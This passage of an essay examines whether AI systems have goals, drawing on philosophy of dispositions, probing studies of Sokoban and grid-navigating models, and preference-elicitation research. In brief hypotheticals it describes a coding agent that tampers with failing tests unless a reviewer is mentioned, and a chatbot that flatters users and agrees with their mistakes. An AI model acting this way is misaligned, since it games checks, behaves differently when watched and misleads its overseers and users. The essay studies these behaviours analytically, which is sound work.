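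Accuracy can't be a criterion for desires, because Ben's desire is not defective when Marvin is cheerful. Desires need a connection with action instead. Friedman and Duede take one set of criteria from work on language agents, and it closely follows Fodor. A desire should have content and causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology should largely hold of it. The most important generalisation is that a system with the desire is disposed to act in ways that would bring about the desire's content if the system's beliefs were true.

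The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have desires, using a longer list that treats desire as a cluster of features. A system that desires something tends to act to bring it about, take pleasure when it seems to have happened, believe that it is good, attend to reasons for it, and notice information that bears on it. Systems with desires also tend to want what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain. To have desires, a system needs enough of these features, but not all of them. Researchers can test a network for the features that involve action and attention. There is no agreed test for whether a network takes pleasure in anything, so a verdict based on this list depends heavily on how many features count as enough.

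Both lists include a disposition to act, and because of this requirement Goldstein and Levinstein stop short of saying that language models have desires. They do find some evidence of stable dispositions. In experiments with the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, an earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the responder. Coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their plans when something fails.

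On the other hand, a user sets the agent's objective, and each session typically starts with no memory of the last. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has also argued that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence the agent's behaviour, and no clear hierarchy of goals unites them.

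Goldstein and Levinstein regard the representations as well supported and the action dispositions as an open question. They think a representationalist will find that question easier to settle than an interpretationist will, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but much less behavioural evidence than they have for people. Instability remains a problem even with complete access. If a representation steers the model under one prompt but has no effect under a slightly different one, it is doubtful that the representation plays the role of a desire.

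### Plans in a box-pushing network

Researchers have come closer to finding goal-like states in small networks that play games. By 2024 they had found representations of the maze in maze-solving networks and signs of looking ahead in a chess-playing network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network also forms plans and acts on them.

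Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learnt by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep track, for each square, of the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. They labelled the squares by watching what the agent went on to do, then trained linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, to predict those labels in advance. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already done much of the computation needed to predict the labels.

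The decoded directions usually formed paths linking boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some cases the network replaced an unworkable route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

The researchers edited these plans to check that the agent was using them. They built 200 versions of levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long route to the boxes. They added the pattern that the probe had learnt for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, compared with around 30% when they added random patterns of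 similar size. Editing the planned route of a box worked in 56 to 81% of cases, still much more often than adding random patterns did.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar Sokoban network and found they could read its plans without a probe. The network's activations form 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that lines up with the board. In many of these channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 such "path channels" had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

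They also worked out how the network builds a plan. Its weights start short stretches of path at the boxes and targets, extend them one square at a time, and cut them back when they run into obstacles. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

These experiments provide good evidence of plans, but a plan is different from the goal it serves. Several channels mark where the targets are, but this is a belief-like state, because an agent that had to keep boxes off the targets would need it too. Taufeeque and colleagues sort the channels into groups, none of which represents the outcome "every box is on a target", although they could not interpret 21 of the channels. The targets seem to be goals because of how the weights build paths backward from them.

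In Chalmers's terms, this resembles a standing attitude whose content the network's activations never represent explicitly. Someone who agrees with Fodor that a desire requires a representation of what the system wants might say that the agent has only a disposition from training, not a desire. A less strict representationalist could count the target channels and the path-growing weights as the goal, because together they represent a place and steer boxes towards it. The experiments don't distinguish between these descriptions.

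### A language model on a grid

Language models are much larger and harder to analyse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests, probes and patching to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The researchers gave the model square grids drawn in text, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. The prompt told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. It could see the whole grid. When the researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, the model backtracked needlessly and ran into walls, which would have made it hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or the goal.

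The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's success therefore depended on how hard the route was and not on incidental features of the layout.

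The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, which had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

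Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learnt in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt. But the prompt explained at some length how keys open doors, so the model may have thought the key was part of the task. Its moves alone don't show whether it made detours because it was attracted to keys or because it falsely believed it needed one.

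Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. Each probe took activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was on that square. A non-linear probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, was right about 70 to 76% of the time. On the grids where it did best, a linear probe was right only 39% of the time.

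The non-linear probe decoded an imprecise map. It marked the true goal square as a goal in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighbouring squares too. Its single best guess was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. The need for a non-linear probe also makes the result harder to interpret. The grid was in the prompt, and the more computation a probe can do, the more likely it is to reconstruct a map that the model never computed. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this worry about Othello-GPT.

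If the model was acting on this map, some of its mistakes on the real grid should be optimal moves on the map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

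Their other figures weaken that conclusion. The real grid explained the model's moves better than the decoded map did. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, averaged over the five grid sizes. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The model must have been using information that the probe missed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their method forced a blurry map into one exact position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

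They also looked for plans, using a decoder that predicted up to ten moves at once. From activations recorded just after the model finished its written reasoning, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to decode. From the activations before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, but that is a low baseline, since a decoder that recovered only the first direction and repeated it would do better on any straight path. The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The activations seem to hold less information about the grid and more about the next move as the model gets closer to acting.

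The researchers used patching experiments to test whether the model used any of this information. They made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other, both at the tokens that described the grid and at the places where their probes had read the map. Patching a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs, but patching all the layers at once did, though only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer.

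Patching every layer is an imprecise test. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid in effect gives it the other grid, and replacing everything at the token just before the answer more or less copies the answer across. The result confirms the undisputed point that the move depends on what the model has read, but it does not identify a map that the model uses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers, and acknowledge that the causal link remains to be shown. The Sokoban studies provide stronger evidence on this point, because editing a single layer was enough to redirect the agent.

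The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-OSS-20B carries rough information about where things are on the grid and, more weakly, about where it will move. It leaves open whether any state in the model represents reaching G as something to bring about. A probe that locates G has found something belief-like, because a model told to avoid G would also need to know its position. To look for a goal, researchers could keep the grid the same, change the instruction from reaching G to avoiding it, and search for activations that reverse the model's moves when copied from one run to the other. A goal found this way would still have come from the prompt. Whether the model has any lasting goal is a separate question, and the study's only hint of one is the model's detours towards useless keys.

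### Attitudes that differ only across contexts

Friedman and Duede doubt that better probes would solve the problem, because some attitudes differ only in how they behave across contexts. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A climber may believe that an old rope will hold and still plan her climb as if it will snap, because her life depends on it. In a gym with thick mats, she would plan as if it will hold. Her belief about the rope is the same in both places, but what she accepts when planning changes with the stakes.

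An acceptance can meet most of the criteria for belief. It guides behaviour, can occur across many subjects, and has to fit with other acceptances to some degree. A belief differs in that it responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. A probe trained to separate sentences labelled "true" from those labelled "false" can't detect this difference. It may not even be tracking truth, since sorting the sentences by whether experts widely believe them would produce nearly the same labels.

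The same difficulty arises for goals. A model that steers towards G because of its prompt might have the same activations on the grid as one that would head for G under any instructions. Friedman and Duede suspect that perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires, and that researchers will need to see what it does as its environment varies.

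They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, so that they don't jam each other's sense of location. Scientists first studied this response by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. They later observed how the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce much more local signals. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would have missed without the behavioural work.

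A defender of the representational reading can reply that a probe can be used in more than one context. Researchers could train it in one setting and run it in others, varying the stakes and the evidence one at a time. A state that changes only with the evidence is more like a belief, and one that changes with the stakes is more like an acceptance. Researchers could also patch activations in the same settings to find out where the state has an effect.

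Friedman and Duede allow for this reply. They say that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research task in itself, and their own proposal combines internal methods with behavioural tests across many contexts. Their objection is therefore strong against conclusions drawn from one probe and one dataset, but much weaker against the idea that attitudes are internal states. If a model's outputs differ between two contexts, its weights and activations produce that difference, so there is an internal cause to find, and behavioural tests help researchers work out what to look for.

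Internal evidence can also answer questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the retrained mouse's cheese-seeking pattern is still present in lit rooms. If it were, the mouse's makers would have to decide whether to call it a desire, since it would have the role of one only in the dark. A state's role also includes what it would do in rooms that nobody has tried, so a claim that a network contains a desire is partly a claim about how the network would behave under other conditions. The representational reading does not specify how many of those conditions matter.

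## Is a goal only a pattern of conditional behaviour?

On the dispositional reading, having a goal is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways under different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. Even though nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and just as natural to say that he wants his party to win.

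Everything has dispositions, including things that have no goals. Glass tends to break when something hits it, and sugar tends to dissolve in water. A dispositionalist therefore has to say which patterns of conditional behaviour amount to a goal.

### More than one if-then rule

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle started with simple cases in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A pane of glass can be brittle without ever breaking, because calling it brittle only means that it would shatter if something struck it. Brittleness, like a smoker's habit, is what Ryle called a single-track disposition, because it shows itself in much the same way every time.

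Most human dispositions show up in many different ways. Jane Austen had to describe what the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* did, said, thought and felt in many situations to show her particular kind of pride, because no single reaction would have captured it. Beliefs also show up in many ways. A skater may insist that the ice is safe, but if he stays near the edge of the pond and calls his children back from the middle, he doubts it.

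Ryle's account of motives comes closest to an account of goals. In *The Concept of Mind*, a vain man is someone who, whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, does whatever he thinks will win them. This definition is still an if-then statement, but nobody could replace it with a list of actions, because the actions share only the result he expects from them. He may boast to a stranger, mention a famous friend at dinner, and play down his success in front of someone who dislikes boasting.

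Ryle also explains how one motive can be stronger than another. A man who is very greedy and rather fond of gardening puts more effort into getting rich than into his garden, and will give up his orchids to avoid a small financial loss. For Ryle, the strength of a motive lies in how the man divides his efforts and what he sacrifices, rather than in how intensely he feels. The maze agents in Brown and Young's experiment showed such a ranking when they had to choose between two objects.

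Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known dispositionalist today, applies the idea mainly to belief. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. They would go to the fridge if they wanted a beer, say yes if asked whether there was any, and be surprised to find none. Unlike the behaviourists, Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to feel things and to draw conclusions as part of believing.

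Schwitzgebel thinks believing something is like being an extravert, because a person can fit the profile to some degree. He imagines a man who sincerely argues that women and men are equally intelligent, but is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent comment in a meeting. On Schwitzgebel's view, the man is somewhere between believing and not believing in equality, and once we have described how he acts and feels in different circumstances, there is no further fact about whether he really believes it. If goals work the same way, "does this chatbot want approval?" may have no yes-or-no answer.

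Action-based theories of desire are dispositional too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simplest version, on which a creature wants something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This wrongly implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, since she is disposed to bring about stuttering. A more refined version avoids this result by requiring a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring the thing about, and she doesn't stutter as a means to anything.

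The philosopher Dennis Stampe found a case that the refined version does not exclude. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the belief makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Similarly, a chatbot might make more arithmetic mistakes because of a remark in its prompt that it often makes them.

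Some philosophers answer Stampe by defining a desire as a state whose *function* is to bring something about. Causing double faults is not the function of the tennis player's belief. A trained system's functions, however, would presumably come from training, and they may differ from its dispositions. Training kept whatever made the corner-running mouse go to the corner, because the cheese was usually there. One could argue that this mechanism's function is to get cheese, even though the mouse is disposed to run to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

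### When a disposition does not show

Ryle's account of brittleness suggests a general definition: an object is disposed to respond in way M to condition C if, and only if, it would do M if C occurred. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the main counterexamples to it.

A fragile glass is just as fragile when it is wrapped in enough padding to survive a blow, but by this definition it isn't disposed to break. The padding *masks* the glass's disposition by blocking the process that would lead from the blow to the breakage. In an example from Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions*, a poison is still disposed to kill even if the person who has swallowed it could take an antidote.

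Suppose that a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if touched. A disposition is *finkish* if the event that should reveal it also removes it. The device can also do the reverse, making a dead wire live just before a conductor touches it.

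An object can behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. David Lewis gives the example of a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear the sound, and he would come and tear the dish apart. So the dish would break if struck, but only because of him.

The software around a language model can produce all three effects. A filter that deletes dangerous instructions from a chatbot's answers masks the model's disposition to write them. A service that detects a dangerous question and passes it to a more cautious model is more like Martin's wire, because the model that would have answered is no longer in place when the question arrives. A program that adds compliments to every reply makes a blunt model look like a flatterer. Someone who sees only the final output can't tell what the original model was disposed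 to do.

One repair, from Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), is to hold the object's internal properties fixed. On his account, an object is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause M. This works for the live wire, which would conduct if it kept its free electrons. It doesn't work for the glass, which keeps its molecular structure inside the padding and still doesn't break. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser reformulates the account to handle masks such as the padding as well.

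We could instead describe the condition more precisely by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without padding*, but not when struck with it. We could also add "all else being equal", but then we need to say what has to be equal, because otherwise the claim may be true whatever the glass does.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which C occurs. A fragile glass would break in most situations where something strikes it, even though it would survive in a few. This also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. But there are infinitely many such situations, and there is no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

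These repairs matter for any AI model whose behaviour depends on a cue. Suppose a coding agent tampers with failing tests unless its prompt mentions that someone will review them. We could say that it is disposed to tamper when no reviewer is mentioned, or that it is disposed to tamper in general and mentioning a reviewer masks this disposition. Both descriptions fit its behaviour so far, but under the second, tampering is the default, which gives us more reason to expect it in unfamiliar contexts.

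The agent also differs from the packed glass because what stops it is part of the agent. The philosopher Sungho Choi argues that objects cannot contain finks for their own dispositions. On his view, something with the structure of fragile glass isn't fragile if it also has an inner mechanism that would change that structure at the first blow. Handfield agrees and extends the point to masks, but several other philosophers reject it. If Choi and Handfield are right, the agent has no masked disposition to tamper when the prompt mentions a reviewer, though it may have one if their critics are right. The same disagreement affects whether retraining can leave an old goal masked.

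### Reading a goal off a policy

We can think of a policy as a table of probabilities with a row for every context and a column for every action. The full table for a language model would be far too large to write out. Suppose that the table for the retrained mouse looks like this:

| Room | Cheese | Probability of going left | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Left | 0.95 | 0.05 |
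| Dark | Right | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Lit | Left | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Lit | Right | 0.95 | 0.05 |

On the dispositional reading, a claim about a goal summarises part of such a table. "It seeks cheese in the dark" summarises the top two rows and omits the exact probabilities. The policy is conditional because the lamp reverses how the mouse responds to the cheese, even though it has nothing to do with where the cheese is. Switching on the lamp changes which row applies but leaves the entries as they were, so nothing in the table is finkish. The mouse would be finkish if the lamp started a round of retraining that changed those entries.

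A simplified version of Manley and Wasserman's proposal shows how to get from the rows to a claim about the mouse in general. We give each context *c* a weight *w(c)*, so that the weights add up to 1, and calculate the mouse's overall tendency to approach cheese:

Σ *w(c)* × P(approach | *c*)

If lit rooms have a total weight of one in a thousand, the result is 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05, or about 0.949. If they have a weight of one half, it is 0.5. The mouse's policy is the same in both cases, but it is strongly disposed to approach cheese under the first weighting and has no overall tendency either way under the second. Anyone who says that a model has a goal "in general" relies on a weighting like these, even if they didn't choose it deliberately.

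### Why not every table describes a goal

A robot that turns left whatever happens also has a policy, and we could say that its goal is to turn left. We could say of any system that its goal is to do exactly what its table specifies, but that would explain nothing. Ryle's examples suggest three ways to exclude such cases, although he was mostly discussing skill and intelligence rather than desire.

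One test for a goal is whether the behaviour extends across many contexts. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye once may have been lucky. If he can still hit it, or come close, when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves, he is a marksman. The test excludes flukes, but the left-turning robot passes it because it turns left everywhere. Hardness passes too. Ryle himself counts it as many-sided, since a hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. The test may also be too strict, because a chess program can aim to win without doing anything outside chess. So breadth is better evidence of how general a goal is than of whether there is one.

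Flexible choice of means is a better test. The vain man does different things to get the same result, whereas the many effects of hardness have no common result. We can test for this flexibility by changing which action leads to the outcome. Suppose we rewire the mouse so that its command for "left" now takes it right. If it has only a habit of giving that command when it detects cheese on the left, it will keep going the wrong way. If it is pursuing cheese, it should switch commands once it has evidence of the change. A network with fixed weights can do this only if its context includes the results of its earlier moves.

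The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on text grids sometimes fetched keys it had no use for, so some of its key-fetching may have been more like a habit than pursuit of a goal.

Reaching the same end by different routes isn't enough for a goal either. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl will roll to the bottom, by a different route each time, but it will stay behind a ridge if getting past means going uphill first. A dog on the wrong side of a fence from its dinner may run away from the food to reach the gate. The dog passes the test of recovery after obstruction, and the ball fails it. Ryle's marksman passes a version of this test when his second shot goes wide and his next few get closer to the centre. The box-pushing network that Bush and colleagues studied passed another when it replaced an unworkable route with a longer one.

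Recovery by itself isn't a good test for a goal, because even a thermostat keeps the boiler running for longer after someone opens a window. The thermostat has no choice of means. Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because a mouse that gives up at a wall may not want the cheese very much or may not have noticed the gap at the far end.

A system that passes all three tests for the same outcome has something much more like a goal than glass or a thermostat does. But we need a candidate outcome to run the tests, and they don't settle how flexible or persistent a system must be to have a goal. The tests also cover only behaviour, so Block's machine with its stored conversations could pass them, and a consistent dispositionalist has to accept that.

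### Dispositions need not be rational

Dennett's stance reading is also about patterns of behaviour, but it assumes that the agent is rational. A dispositionalist only has to identify the dispositions that typically go with a goal, and some of these may be irrational. Ryle's vain man rejects criticism even when listening to it would make others admire him more. Someone taking the intentional stance has to treat this as evidence against his desire for admiration, or explain it by a false belief or a competing desire. A dispositionalist can count rejecting criticism as one of the dispositions typical of vanity.

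This freedom makes dispositions less useful for prediction, because a list of typical dispositions, unlike an assumption of rationality, does not let us work out what to expect in situations that nobody has observed. Action-based theories of desire recover some of this predictive power by adding that creatures do what they believe will work. That is already a modest assumption of rationality, and as a dispositionalist relies on it more, the two readings differ less.

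Interpretationists usually include only observable behaviour in the pattern, while Schwitzgebel also includes feelings such as surprise. Nobody knows how to check a chatbot for feelings, so anyone who applies his account to AI must either leave them out or accept that part of the pattern is unknown.

### Can we define goals without mentioning beliefs?

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm raised a standard objection to dispositional accounts. Goals produce behaviour only together with beliefs, so we can't define wanting cheese as going left when the cheese is on the left. A mouse that wanted the cheese but thought it was on the right would go right. We could add "if the mouse believes that the cheese is on the left", but then our definition of a desire mentions a belief, and a definition of that belief would have to mention desires.

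Schwitzgebel and other "liberal" dispositionalists accept this circle, because they are not trying to define mental states in non-mental terms. That is reasonable when describing people, whose beliefs and desires we often know something about. It is less helpful with an AI model if we don't know what it believes or wants.

Another reply is to define beliefs and desires together. We first list the typical causes and effects of both. For example, seeing cheese on the left tends to cause the belief that it is there, and this belief and a desire for cheese together tend to cause a move to the left. We then replace "the belief" with X and "the desire" with Y, and say that the mouse has some states X and Y related in these ways to each other, to what it sees and to what it does. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, uses neither "belief" nor "desire", so the definition is no longer circular.

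Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, often use this method. Schlosser (2020) argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can use it too, if they let X and Y stand for whatever underlies the dispositions. Their definition then refers to internal states, even if it doesn't describe them.

In practice, it is still hard to tell one motive from another. Ryle imagines a man who gives up a well-paid job for a humble government post. He may have done it to avoid military service or out of patriotism. We can ask him, but he may not be frank, even with himself. It is better to look at whether, on other occasions, he seems timid and dislikes being ordered about, or seems indifferent to money and willing to make sacrifices for the war. Similarly, examining more rows of a policy can count against some combinations of belief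 and desire, though more than one may remain.

### Do dispositions explain anything?

If wanting to please is just a tendency to do things like flattering people, then "the chatbot flatters users because it wants to please them" may seem an empty explanation. A character in a Molière play gives a similar one by saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

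Ryle replies that there are two kinds of explanation. We can say that a glass broke because a stone hit it, which identifies a cause, or because it was brittle, which treats the breakage as an instance of something general about the glass. He calls a statement of the second kind an "inference-ticket", because it entitles us to predict what else the thing will do. Explaining the chatbot's flattery by saying that it wants to please is useful in this way, because wanting to please affects many kinds of behaviour. It gives us reason to expect that the chatbot will also agree with users' mistakes, soften bad news, and stop flattering anyone who says they hate it. Opium's dormitive virtue supports far fewer predictions, because it has only one effect. But neither explanation identifies a mechanism, so an engineer who wanted to remove the chatbot's tendency would not learn which weights to change.

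Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, make this point about belief. They grant that traits can help us predict and understand behaviour. For example, we can expect a conscientious person not to leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they argue that a theory of belief must also explain how beliefs cause actions. A disposition causes nothing without an event to trigger it, so the dispositionalist may say that the cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the underlying cause can't be a type of brain state, because researchers have found no brain areas that correspond to particular beliefs. If it is a mental representation instead, then the dispositionalist has conceded that representations cause the actions.

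Defenders of the representational view cite experiments in which people are faster and more accurate when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although the correct pile is the same. They attribute the difference to the negations in the second instruction, which people must process for each card. A dispositionalist can report that people given the second instruction sort more slowly, but this doesn't explain why.

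In another experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". After a 3 appeared too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. This suggests that the mind automatically applies a rule of inference to representations with the right structure.

Schwitzgebel replies that nobody thinks extraverts must have an inner switch set to "E". Something inside them explains their behaviour, but in his view that is no reason to define extraversion by it. He allows that a matching representation might be present whenever someone believes something. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he promises to abandon dispositionalism if scientists identify the exact structure that a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school.

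Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists also face problems. For example, a person might have a huge number of nearly equivalent representations of the same fact, and representationalists have to say which are stored and which one caused a particular action. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, are not persuaded by his version of dispositionalism.

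The experiments are good evidence that people have structured representations, but they do not show that a belief *is* one of them. Whether it is depends partly on whether we want "belief" to mean a mechanism or the pattern of behaviour that the mechanism produces. The same choice arises for goals in neural networks, where researchers can study the mechanism much more directly. They have found plans in box-pushing networks, but for the lasting goals that people attribute to chatbots, they can often describe only dispositions.

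The two sides would also investigate the retrained mouse differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a person can store contradictory beliefs in separate parts of the mind and use them in different situations. By analogy, the mouse might have one mechanism for seeking cheese and another for avoiding it, and the light might determine which one takes effect. Researchers could test this by disabling each mechanism in turn and checking whether the other still worked. If they found both mechanisms, Schwitzgebel could accept that these explain the mouse's dispositions and still maintain that the mouse only partly wants cheese.

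## Do the preferences that language models report work as goals?

Researchers can ask a language model what it wants, which they can't do with the retrained mouse. One answer is weak evidence, since the model may only be playing a role. Researchers have therefore asked each model thousands of questions, and they have found a good deal of order in the answers. It is harder to tell whether a model that reliably says it prefers one outcome will act to bring it about.

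### How to turn choices into a ranking

The usual method is paired-choice elicitation, and the best-known study to use it is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders because a model with no clear favourite often picked the same letter every time. The answers gave them a probability for each pair, such as an 80% chance of choosing a kayak over a parrot.

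The next step is to give every outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1, the parrot has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If the kayak's mean were 2, the prediction would be about 98%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the choices the model actually made.

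Some set of utilities will always fit the model's choices best, so the researchers test the utilities on choices they left out of the fitting. The test is demanding because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. No set of utilities could predict the choices well if many of them were circular, with the model choosing the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over a horse and the horse over the kayak.

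Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that larger ones had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular was below 1%. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices better as models grew. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems that guide their decisions. To test whether these values guide decisions, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

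Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country, where N is the number of lives, and finding the numbers of lives that had equal utility. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the first equals ten in the second when the first country's *b* is higher by about 2.3*a*. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest difference in utility produces a large ratio of lives, so these figures are sensitive to small errors in the utilities.

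### Does the ranking survive a change of wording?

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave much the same rankings when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the questions after long passages of software engineering text.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Changing only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Khan and colleagues also report that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

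The two sets of results are compatible. A ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to a 10% fall in poverty can stay much the same even if outcomes ranked close together change places. But the most striking claims, such as the one about American and Japanese lives, concern outcomes that are quite similar.

Many forced choices may also hide a lack of preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. These answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the stated preferences, depending on the model. Some models may say "depends" because their training discouraged them from taking sides, so the answer does not prove that they have no preference. Still, a forced choice can make a slight but consistent leaning look like a firm preference.

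In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found a kind of inconsistency that a check on held-out choices can miss. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. To be consistent, a model that prefers a large fall in poverty to a small one should choose the large fall over a free horse at least as often as it chooses the small fall over the horse.

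When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared all seven versions with an outside outcome, their choices followed the right order in only 59.5% of cases, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across models. This test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Most sequences still rose overall, and a version's position predicted held-out choices well. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one was the most consistent, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. All three became more consistent when they could reason before answering.

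These rankings are real patterns in Dennett's sense, because a short list of utilities summarises thousands of choices with some errors. Their finer details depend a good deal on how researchers ask the questions.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

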